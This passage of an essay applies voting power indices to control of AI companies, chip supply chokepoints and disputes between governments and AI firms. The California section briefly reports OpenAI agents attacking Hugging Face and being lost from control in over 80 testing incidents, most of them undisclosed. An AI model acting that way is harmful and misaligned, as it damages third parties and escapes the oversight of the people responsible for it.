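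In the 49 companies where the largest holding was above 30%, the Shapley-Shubik index exceeded 0.9 in only three or four, depending on the assumption about the missing shares, while the Banzhaf index did so in 32 or 33. Leech rejected the Shapley-Shubik index for this purpose and found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

That verdict is a little generous to the Banzhaf index. Two thirds is not "almost always", and for holdings of 20–30% the index exceeded 0.9 in only 7 to 14 of 85 companies, which is hardly "often". Leech would answer that in the exceptions the largest shareholder has a strong rival. The only company with a holding above 40% and a Banzhaf index below 0.95 was the M and G Group, where a 43% shareholder faced another with 32%.

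The Banzhaf index may also be right for the wrong reason. It assumes that small shareholders vote independently, but a bad year can turn most of them against the management at once. Berle and Means instead argued that a large shareholder can collect the votes of scattered owners. Low turnout also helps, because a 25% shareholder has a majority alone if fewer than a third of the other votes are cast.

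Leech also limited the claim to decisions about what a company does. A 25% shareholder with an index near 1 can't vote itself all the profits, because company law and stock exchange rules protect the other shareholders. This fits the view that the Banzhaf index measures influence and the Shapley-Shubik index measures a share of a prize.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

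| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

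For decisions by simple majority, these weights make the founders' company a dictator with an index of 100% and everyone else a dummy, however the other 49.9% is divided. The filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). New shares can't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

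The founders' company has its own voting game, in which a majority of the founders decides how to cast the company's vote. With seven founders, each has a Banzhaf index of 20/64, or 31.3%. If no majority agrees, the founders' share follows the Class A votes. This can't happen while all seven vote yes or no, but it can when the number of founders is even. If six founders voted independently and were equally likely to vote yes or no, they would split 3–3 in 31.3% of votes, and the ordinary shareholders would decide. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days.

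The founders completely control the general vote but not the board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), that vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four. The Trust has no general votes, so a voting power index for the shareholder meeting gives it a score of zero. Its trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors by majority vote.

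An appointment right gives its holder less power if the holder doesn't use it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it was in October, before the share sale. One of the Trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left six directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the three directors chosen by the Trust had disagreed with the other three, Amodei's side would have won.

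If seven directors vote independently, each has a Banzhaf index of 31.3%. If there are only six and the chief executive has a casting vote, the chief executive's index is 62.5% and each other director's is 25%. There is no evidence that Anthropic's directors vote in camps, but a single empty seat removed the Trust's majority.

The Trust's power is also limited because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the Trust to run it after that. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, reports that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Public shareholders would then gain real votes but could not replace all the directors at once.

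Shareholders vote on directors and general proposals, but not on how to train Claude, when to release a model or what it should refuse to do. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the Trust doesn't decide these things either, since under the filing it has no authority over strategy or daily management. Executives and staff make these choices under the board's supervision. The Trust's main influence therefore comes from its ability to replace a majority of the board.

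### OpenAI

The power to appoint directors matters even more at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. These are ownership shares, not a full list of voting weights, so we can't calculate a power index from them. On votes alone, neither Microsoft nor the Foundation would be in control, much like Liberty's two largest shareholders.

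The Foundation has the right to appoint all the directors of the business and to remove them at any time. New investors can shrink its stake without affecting that right. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds without a shareholder vote. At first, though, nearly the same people sat on both boards, which made it less likely that one would overrule the other.

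A valid vote also settled little at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that then controlled the company fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on that board. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign and join Microsoft.

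A voting power index of the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman would have given Microsoft and the employees no power. That would have been accurate for the vote itself, since neither could have stopped the board from firing him. But the directors could not keep him out without losing most of the company's staff.

### Meta

Votes come much closer to showing who is in charge at Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama and Muse models. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. In 2025 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owned nearly all the Class B shares, which gave him about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares. If he had opposed a proposal that every other shareholder supported, it would have failed with about 39% of the votes.

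Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders' company both have an index of 100%, but Zuckerberg can elect the whole board because no trust or foundation appoints any of its members. He also doesn't have to win a majority among co-founders. New Class A shares do dilute his votes, but other shareholders' votes would have to grow by more than half before he lost his majority.

Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

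Meta's shareholders, like Anthropic's, don't vote on which models to build or whether to publish their weights. Zuckerberg makes or delegates those decisions as chief executive. His votes make it nearly impossible for other shareholders to remove him over those decisions.

### Owners without votes

According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, so they have no voting power in general matters. If they sell these shares to unaffiliated buyers, the shares generally convert to Class A shares, which carry votes. Those votes would have no power as long as the founders hold 50.1% of the vote.

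Seven companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of the seven sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Their contracts give them rights that their shares don't. AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and paid half of that at the sale. Google had offered another $20 billion of conditional financing, and its $10 billion purchase reduced that offer to $10 billion. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers to finance some of the rent on it.

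Anthropic's spending commitments are large enough to affect the directors' decisions. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the October filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner puts all of Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about 60% of the $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the share sales.

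A supplier could therefore change what Anthropic is able to train by delaying a delivery or refusing to extend credit, without a shareholder vote. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The suppliers would also lose from harming a customer that owes them so much and whose shares they own.

### Control through chains of owners

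Shareholders can control companies through other companies, which an index of one shareholder meeting doesn't capture. If A owns 51% of B and B owns 51% of C, A can decide every ordinary vote in C while having a claim to only 26% of its profits. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, review the methods that researchers use to measure power in such networks. They sort them into six families:

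- *centrality* measures, which score a company by its position and links;
- *game-theoretic* measures, which include the Shapley-Shubik index;
- *concentration* measures, which show how unequally control is spread across the whole network;
- *flow-based* measures, which follow influence along chains of ownership;
- *optimisation* measures, which treat control as a goal to reach at the best balance of cost and benefit;
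- *hybrid* measures, which combine the game-theoretic and flow-based approaches.

Abeltino and colleagues ask how well each method identifies the *ultimate controller* at the end of a chain of control and the intermediaries along it. At Anthropic, the founders' company is an intermediary and the founders are the ultimate controllers of the general vote. The chain behind the Trust's four directors ends with the trustees.

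The answer depends on what researchers enter as a link. *Degree centrality*, the simplest measure in the review, adds up the weights of an actor's links:

$$C_D(n_i) = \sum_j a_{ij}$$

Here *aᵢⱼ* is the strength of the link between actors *i* and *j*. If researchers measure links to Anthropic by percentage of shares held, Amazon scores 14.6, Google 13.4, and the Trust and the founders' company almost zero. If they use the percentage of general votes, the founders' company scores 50.1 and the other three score zero. To reflect the Trust's power to choose most of the board, researchers would have to add appointment rights as a separate kind of link.

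A network can still show ties between rival companies that no single company's votes reveal. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI in 2025 and bought shares in OpenAI's rival Anthropic a year later. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and competes with it through its Gemini models.

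## Why does leverage over AI chips not behave like a vote?

The chip makers that bought shares in Anthropic have no general votes there, but Anthropic can't train its models without chips. This gives the chip makers *leverage*, the ability to change another party's decision through what one can give or withhold. Governments also have leverage if they control what a chip maker may export. Making an advanced AI chip requires several companies that nobody can quickly replace, so the supply chain looks like a voting body in which every member has a veto.

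### Who makes an AI chip

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, using software that comes largely from American firms. A *foundry* makes chips that other companies design, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC uses light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called *lithography*. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced circuits. Each costs between $150 million and $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

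Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) compares the steps in this chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score.

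| Step | Score | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

The scores for rare earths and gallium reflect China's dominance. Three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and one firm does close to 90% of the packaging that AI chips need.

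The steps near the bottom of the table are *chokepoints*, which few suppliers control and buyers cannot easily replace. Akimitsu argues that a chokepoint is dangerous because buyers could lose the input, and that a higher price would matter much less. Each input is such a small part of the final product's cost that even a large price rise barely changes that cost. A vote therefore seems a reasonable model, since each supplier either takes part or doesn't.

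### A vote among three suppliers

Suppose a chip gets made only if a designer, a foundry and a toolmaker all agree. I made up this game with Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in mind. Only one of the eight possible coalitions wins, so the ability to act is 12.5%. As with three voters who must be unanimous, each company has a Banzhaf index of 25% and a third of the power on the normalised Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices.

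These figures would be the same for any three companies, because the rule assumes that none of them can be replaced. They also depend on how finely we divide the supply chain. ASML relies on the German companies Zeiss for its EUV mirrors and Trumpf for its lasers. If we count Zeiss and Trumpf as separate players, ASML's share falls from a third to a fifth.

The game makes six assumptions:

- the rule is fixed;
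- the result is either yes or no;
- no player has a substitute;
- nobody retaliates on other matters;
- the list of players is stable;
- each government and its companies act as one.

### The talks over ASML

From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales to China. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a blog post by Dylan that previews a forthcoming paper, gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials. Dylan chose ASML because it is one of the strongest chokepoints a medium-sized country controls. If it gave the Dutch no leverage, weaker chokepoints would be unlikely to help other countries.

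ASML has never shipped EUV machines to China. The talks were about an older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China, then urged its allies to do the same. President Joe Biden raised the DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. The two governments reached a deal later that month but didn't publish it. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* suggests that the parties, which included Japan, hoped secrecy would make China less likely to retaliate.

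In June 2023, the Netherlands began to require export licences for ASML's three most advanced DUV chipmaking machines. But in September the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping them until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

In October 2023, the United States extended its export rules to Dutch chipmaking machines with an alignment error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. American export rules usually cover a foreign product only if American content makes up more than a minimum share of it, but the United States set the minimum for these machines at 0%, so any American content was enough. In January 2024, the Dutch revoked licences for two of the most advanced models. In September 2024, they adopted the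 2.4-nanometre limit themselves, and the American rule then stopped applying to these exports. According to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*, the rules stayed the same but the regulator changed.

A power index would describe this last change very badly. Between October 2023 and September 2024, a Chinese advanced-chip maker needed only an American licence to buy one of the older machines, so the United States was a dictator. After September 2024 it needed only a Dutch licence, so the Netherlands was a dictator and the United States a dummy. The Dutch index rose from zero to 100% when the Netherlands adopted the American policy. Domino Theory mentions reports from that summer that the United States was threatening further controls to make the Dutch restrict the servicing of machines, and says taking over the licensing was the best option the Dutch had left.

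### Did ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

Several events suggest that the Netherlands had leverage over the United States. The United States restricted its own companies before the Dutch restricted ASML, and Lam Research, an American toolmaker, suffered most. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, said publicly that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game". ASML also kept selling for months after the Dutch agreed to restrict exports. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that the United States had forced it to act.

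Dylan gives other explanations for most of this. The United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the deal in advance. The Dutch revoked ASML's licences soon after American officials found out about the extra shipments.

The strongest evidence is the officials' explanation of why the United States didn't act alone sooner. It could have used the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. One official called the rule a "pistol on the table" during the talks. The Biden administration held back mainly because it was committed to its alliances. Some officials also worried that allies would stop using American parts. No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

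Several former officials said they should have acted faster, which doesn't suggest they were hiding a fear of a small ally, though they may not want to admit to one. The Dutch never threatened to cut off the United States, so we can't learn from the interviews how the United States would have responded to such a threat. Based on the interviews, I think ASML alone didn't restrain American policy much. The Netherlands gained some time because it was an ally, which it would have been without ASML.

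A Dutch threat to halt deliveries of ASML's machines would have been hard to believe because ASML depends on the United States. It makes EUV machines under a US Department of Energy licence that grew out of American research in the 1990s, and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light source in San Diego. Halting deliveries would have hurt American chip companies, but the United States could have hurt ASML at least as much. As in the Security Council, a veto is worth less against a country that can act without the veto holder's consent.

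Dylan concludes that a medium-sized country has leverage over a leading power only if:

- it controls something that the leading power can't easily replace;
- the leading power would lose more from a cut-off than the country itself would;
- it can withstand retaliation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for long enough.

The three-supplier game overrates the Dutch position because it includes only the condition about replacement, which ASML meets better than almost any other company.

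Other writers are more optimistic about chokepoints. Chatham House recommends that medium-sized countries specialise in one part of the AI supply chain to gain influence. van Veen, in a Leiden University thesis that also uses interviews with officials, proposes that ASML increases the power the Netherlands has by itself but reduces the power it has through cooperation with others. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, accepts that the ASML case shows the limits of a single chokepoint and suggests that several countries pool their chokepoints in exchange for access to advanced AI.

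In the three-supplier game, if the foundry and the toolmaker always acted together, their joint share would fall from two thirds to a half. Pooling could help in real negotiations, because the leading power would have to retaliate against several countries at once and would lose several inputs if they responded. The game doesn't include retaliation, so it misses this benefit. But nobody has properly tried a coalition of this kind, so there is no evidence that its members would stay together under pressure.

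### Rules, substitutes and players that change

An IMF member can't lower the required majority in the middle of a vote, but the United States changed the rules during the ASML talks by deciding that they covered Dutch machines. It may do so again under the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to the equipment of any ally that didn't. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". If the bill passes, the Dutch could choose whether they or the United States enforced the limits, but would have little say in what the limits are.

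The governments also had to settle which machines to cover, how long ASML could keep shipping and whether it could repair machines it had already sold, rather than answer one yes-or-no question. The MATCH Act would cut off servicing, spare parts and software support for hundreds of DUV machines in China, according to The Economist. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China’s Head* models American chip controls as a Stackelberg game, in which the United States first chooses a level of strictness from a continuous range and China then responds. This model is closer to the real negotiations than a vote is, although it treats the United States as a single decision-maker that needs no help from its allies.

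Substitutes can also be partial. Nikon competes with ASML in DUV immersion machines but not in EUV. The machines that Chinese companies bought in late 2023 partly made up for those they couldn't buy in 2024. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a report that Chinese manufacturers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which are less advanced than the best chips but still useful for AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that chokepoint power depends on stocks, switching costs and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as market share.

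Using a chokepoint may also weaken it over time. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. But Akimitsu finds a similar weakness in China's chokepoints. Mineral deposits are much less geographically concentrated than refining, so other countries could build refineries if they were willing to pay for them.

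It's also hard to say who the players are. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for links between 36 AI developers and other organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after leaving out those that rarely appeared. The list is incomplete because public documents omit private deals. A voting index can't score any member without a full list of members, and in the AI supply chain a new supplier or a new act of Congress can add a player at any time.

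### Rare earths and chip rules

Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of metals, in magnets and many electronic products. In April 2025, China introduced export controls on some of them. In late September, the United States announced its "50% rule", which would extend its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by those already on its lists. The rule would have affected many more Chinese companies.

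In October, China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls and added limits on lithium battery technology and industrial diamonds. According to Jones Day (2025), the new measures also applied outside China and covered affiliates of listed companies, much like the American rule. President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese exports, starting in November.

After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended the 50% rule for a year and dropped the tariff threat, according to Fortune (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was suspending its rule "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing (Kharon).

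This is unusually direct evidence of leverage, because one of the parties described it as an exchange. China also gave up its measure, and the tariff threat and worried financial markets may have influenced both governments. Even so, the United States gave up a rule about technology exports within weeks because of a threat about minerals. No former American official remembered fearing anything similar from the Netherlands. A voting game about chips would leave out rare earths, and so miss one of China's main sources of power over American chip policy.

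China can also repeat its threat, because it can reinstate a suspended control, whereas a vote settles the question. On 9 November 2026, just before Trump's next meeting with Xi, China extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). It later extended a separate suspension, which covers gallium and other minerals bound for the United States, to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

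### Chips that China didn't want to import

The sale of Nvidia's chips to China is closer to a vote in which everyone has a veto. It needs the agreement of at least Nvidia, the American government, the Chinese government and a Chinese buyer, so each has a quarter of the power on either index. But governments and companies often want different things, and neither index takes that into account.

In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After the meeting in South Korea, Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the government began to consider applications one by one. This followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had no formal say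 over licences, but he seems to have done more to change the policy than the Dutch government did with its formal power over ASML's exports.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the United States approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). In July, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

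China was now holding up the sales. Its companies needed computing power, but its government wanted to reduce their dependence on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports. By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China but did not explain why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

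The veto model correctly implies that American permission was not enough, but its result is the same for the years when the United States was blocking the sales and for 2026, when China was. Treating each country as one player would also be misleading, because the Chinese government was refusing chips that Chinese companies wanted, and the American government had earlier refused sales that Nvidia wanted.

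The Dutch government and ASML had a similar conflict, although they often joined calls with American officials together. The scale of ASML's sales to China in late 2023 surprised the government. One American official told Dylan that ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, blamed the government when the Americans complained, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him.

The United States tightened its chip export rules again the same week that Nvidia announced the halt, days before Trump was due in China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over these sales and was preparing for a Chinese response. The threat of tighter rules has less force while China is rejecting chips that the United States has already approved.

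## How much can AI companies and governments make each other do?

Chip exports involve so many governments and companies that it's hard to tell who changed whose mind. Disputes between one government and one company should be easier to follow, and two from 2026 left detailed public records. The US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of the Claude models, and California sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests AI agents.

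### Two limits on Claude

The fullest account of the first dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the defence department had not treated those terms as a security risk. In autumn 2025, the department asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

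On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential, which suggests that Hegseth wanted Claude itself and not just any capable model.

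Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and formally applied the label on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal.

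### What each side could withhold

Anthropic had much less power over military operations than the "veto power" Hegseth accused it of trying to seize. It couldn't see how the military used Claude, and it couldn't change or shut down a model it had already delivered. Its limits on the military's use existed only in the contract. According to Michael, Anthropic offered to let officials call for permission when they needed an exception, which would have been closer to a veto, but only over the two forbidden uses. It could really withhold only its future models, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

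The department's outside option was poor in February and much better by September. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Michael said that some users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had an obvious reason to praise the replacements.

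A voting game can represent this change as one in which a classified AI system needs the department's approval and at least one willing supplier. I calculated the power indices for one, two and three suppliers.

| Willing suppliers | Department, Shapley-Shubik | Each supplier, Shapley-Shubik | Department, Banzhaf | Each supplier, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 75% | 25% |
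| 3 | 75% | 8.3% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

If three suppliers had refused the same uses together, they would have counted as one supplier again, and their joint Shapley-Shubik index would have been 50% instead of 25%. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. The game has to take OpenAI's willingness to make a deal as given, although that willingness weakened Anthropic's position more than any voting rule did.

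Anthropic's outside option was to sell to everyone else, and Hegseth's order to contractors threatened those sales. The company's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic gave that estimate in a lawsuit where a larger loss helped its case, but the estimate is so much larger than the agreement's value that most of the government's leverage must have come from its threat to Anthropic's other business.

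That threat depended on the courts. On 26 March, Lin suspended all of these measures but left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label applied under a second law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work. Lin's technical findings don't fully answer this concern, because a company that can't alter a delivered model could still train the next one differently. Independent testing before delivery might answer it.

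The same appeals court had earlier refused to suspend the label while the case went on. It described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin had found that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic, but her case also covered the ban on contractors, the greatest threat to its other business.

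Three judges did vote on the appeal, and either of the two in the majority could have reversed the result by switching. Anthropic and the department had no votes. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the matter is still open.

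So far, neither side has made the other give way on the two restrictions. The department got AI for "all lawful purposes" from other companies, and Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the military's business. Anthropic still sold shares to the public in November, although by then the court had blocked the ban on contractors.

### A model the government wanted

While the government was defending its ban in court, parts of it were asking for more of Anthropic's technology. On 7 April, the company announced that it would provide a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA began using the model around then.

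The evidence that Anthropic made the government back down is weak. Lin's injunction had already lifted the ban, so agencies could use Mythos without defying the president's order. Anthropic also wanted them to use it, and committed substantial resources at no cost to national security customers. Because both sides wanted the same thing, neither needed leverage over the other. The episode does show that the government's refusal to deal with Anthropic depended on the product.

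### California and OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

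*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The company said it would work with his office on safety standards "for the entire industry". Unlike a court order against OpenAI, such standards would also bind its competitors.

California's leverage over OpenAI comes from the penalties and orders a court could impose. The state isn't a big customer that could take its business elsewhere, and it hasn't threatened to close the company down. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its business. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation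 by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either penalty, since it would affect what the company can build and how fast.

OpenAI has information that the state needs. Bonta alleges that the company disclosed only 27 of the incidents to the public. If he is right, his investigation has already made OpenAI reveal something it had withheld, which is the clearest effect of the state's power so far.

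It's harder to say whether California changed OpenAI's testing. On 26 August, the company reported that it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and sued in November, so neither step can have caused those changes. OpenAI may have expected legal trouble, but the attack alone was a strong reason to act. California would show leverage if it won a change that OpenAI would not otherwise have made, but the court has not yet ruled.

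Companies sometimes threaten to move when a government presses them, but leaving California would not end a lawsuit over what OpenAI has already done. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and adults. Florida also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. The state accuses both of putting speed and profit ahead of users' safety and is seeking damages. A settlement with Bonta over AI agents would not resolve these cases.

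### Four directions of influence

Both disputes began with a government trying to restrict a company. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that researchers pay too much attention to conflicts like these. They sort relations between states and AI companies into four directions. The table lists events from 2026 beside their examples.

| Direction | Example in Singh and Reuel | Event in 2026 |
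|---|---|---|
| State strengthens company | Trump's removal of AI rules and support for the Stargate data centre project | The United States agrees to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China |
| State weakens company | The EU's AI Act and digital laws | The label on Anthropic; California's lawsuit |
| Company strengthens state | DeepSeek's models in Chinese government services and surveillance | OpenAI and xAI replace Claude in military systems |
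| Company weakens state | Political manipulation on Meta's platforms | Anthropic refuses "all lawful uses" and wins in one court |

Nvidia had lobbied for the rule change, though it brought few sales because China held up the chips. Trump's removal of AI rules is a less convincing example of corporate influence. OpenAI and Google welcomed his approach, but he repealed Biden's order on AI as one of his first decisions. He wanted American dominance in AI anyway, so the companies may have been lucky rather than powerful, in Brian Barry's terms.

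The four directions describe who gained or lost, not who made whom do something. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state partly by censoring its models' answers, but Chinese law requires that censorship, so it is also an example of a state constraining a company. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of power and that they leave out each side's countermeasures, which made up most of the dispute over Claude.

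### Why a ranking fails

A voting game doesn't fit these disputes, partly because the American government, as in the ASML talks, could choose which rule applied. It threatened to use one law to compel Anthropic and used two others to exclude it, and when a judge struck down one label, the other remained. Anthropic could also refuse to supply the department and carry on selling to others, whereas a member of the EU Council that votes no and loses still has to obey the law.

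The two sides also cared about different things. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two restrictions, after giving up most of the others without a public fight. A voting power index does not measure how much each party cares about an issue.

The United States government is more powerful than any AI company in the obvious sense that it makes laws and commands an army, and perhaps it could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude by using the Defense Production Act. But someone who knew only that the government was more powerful would have wrongly predicted that the department would get Claude without limits. They would also have struggled to explain why agencies began using Mythos weeks after the president had banned the company's products, or why one federal court stopped what another part of the same government had ordered.

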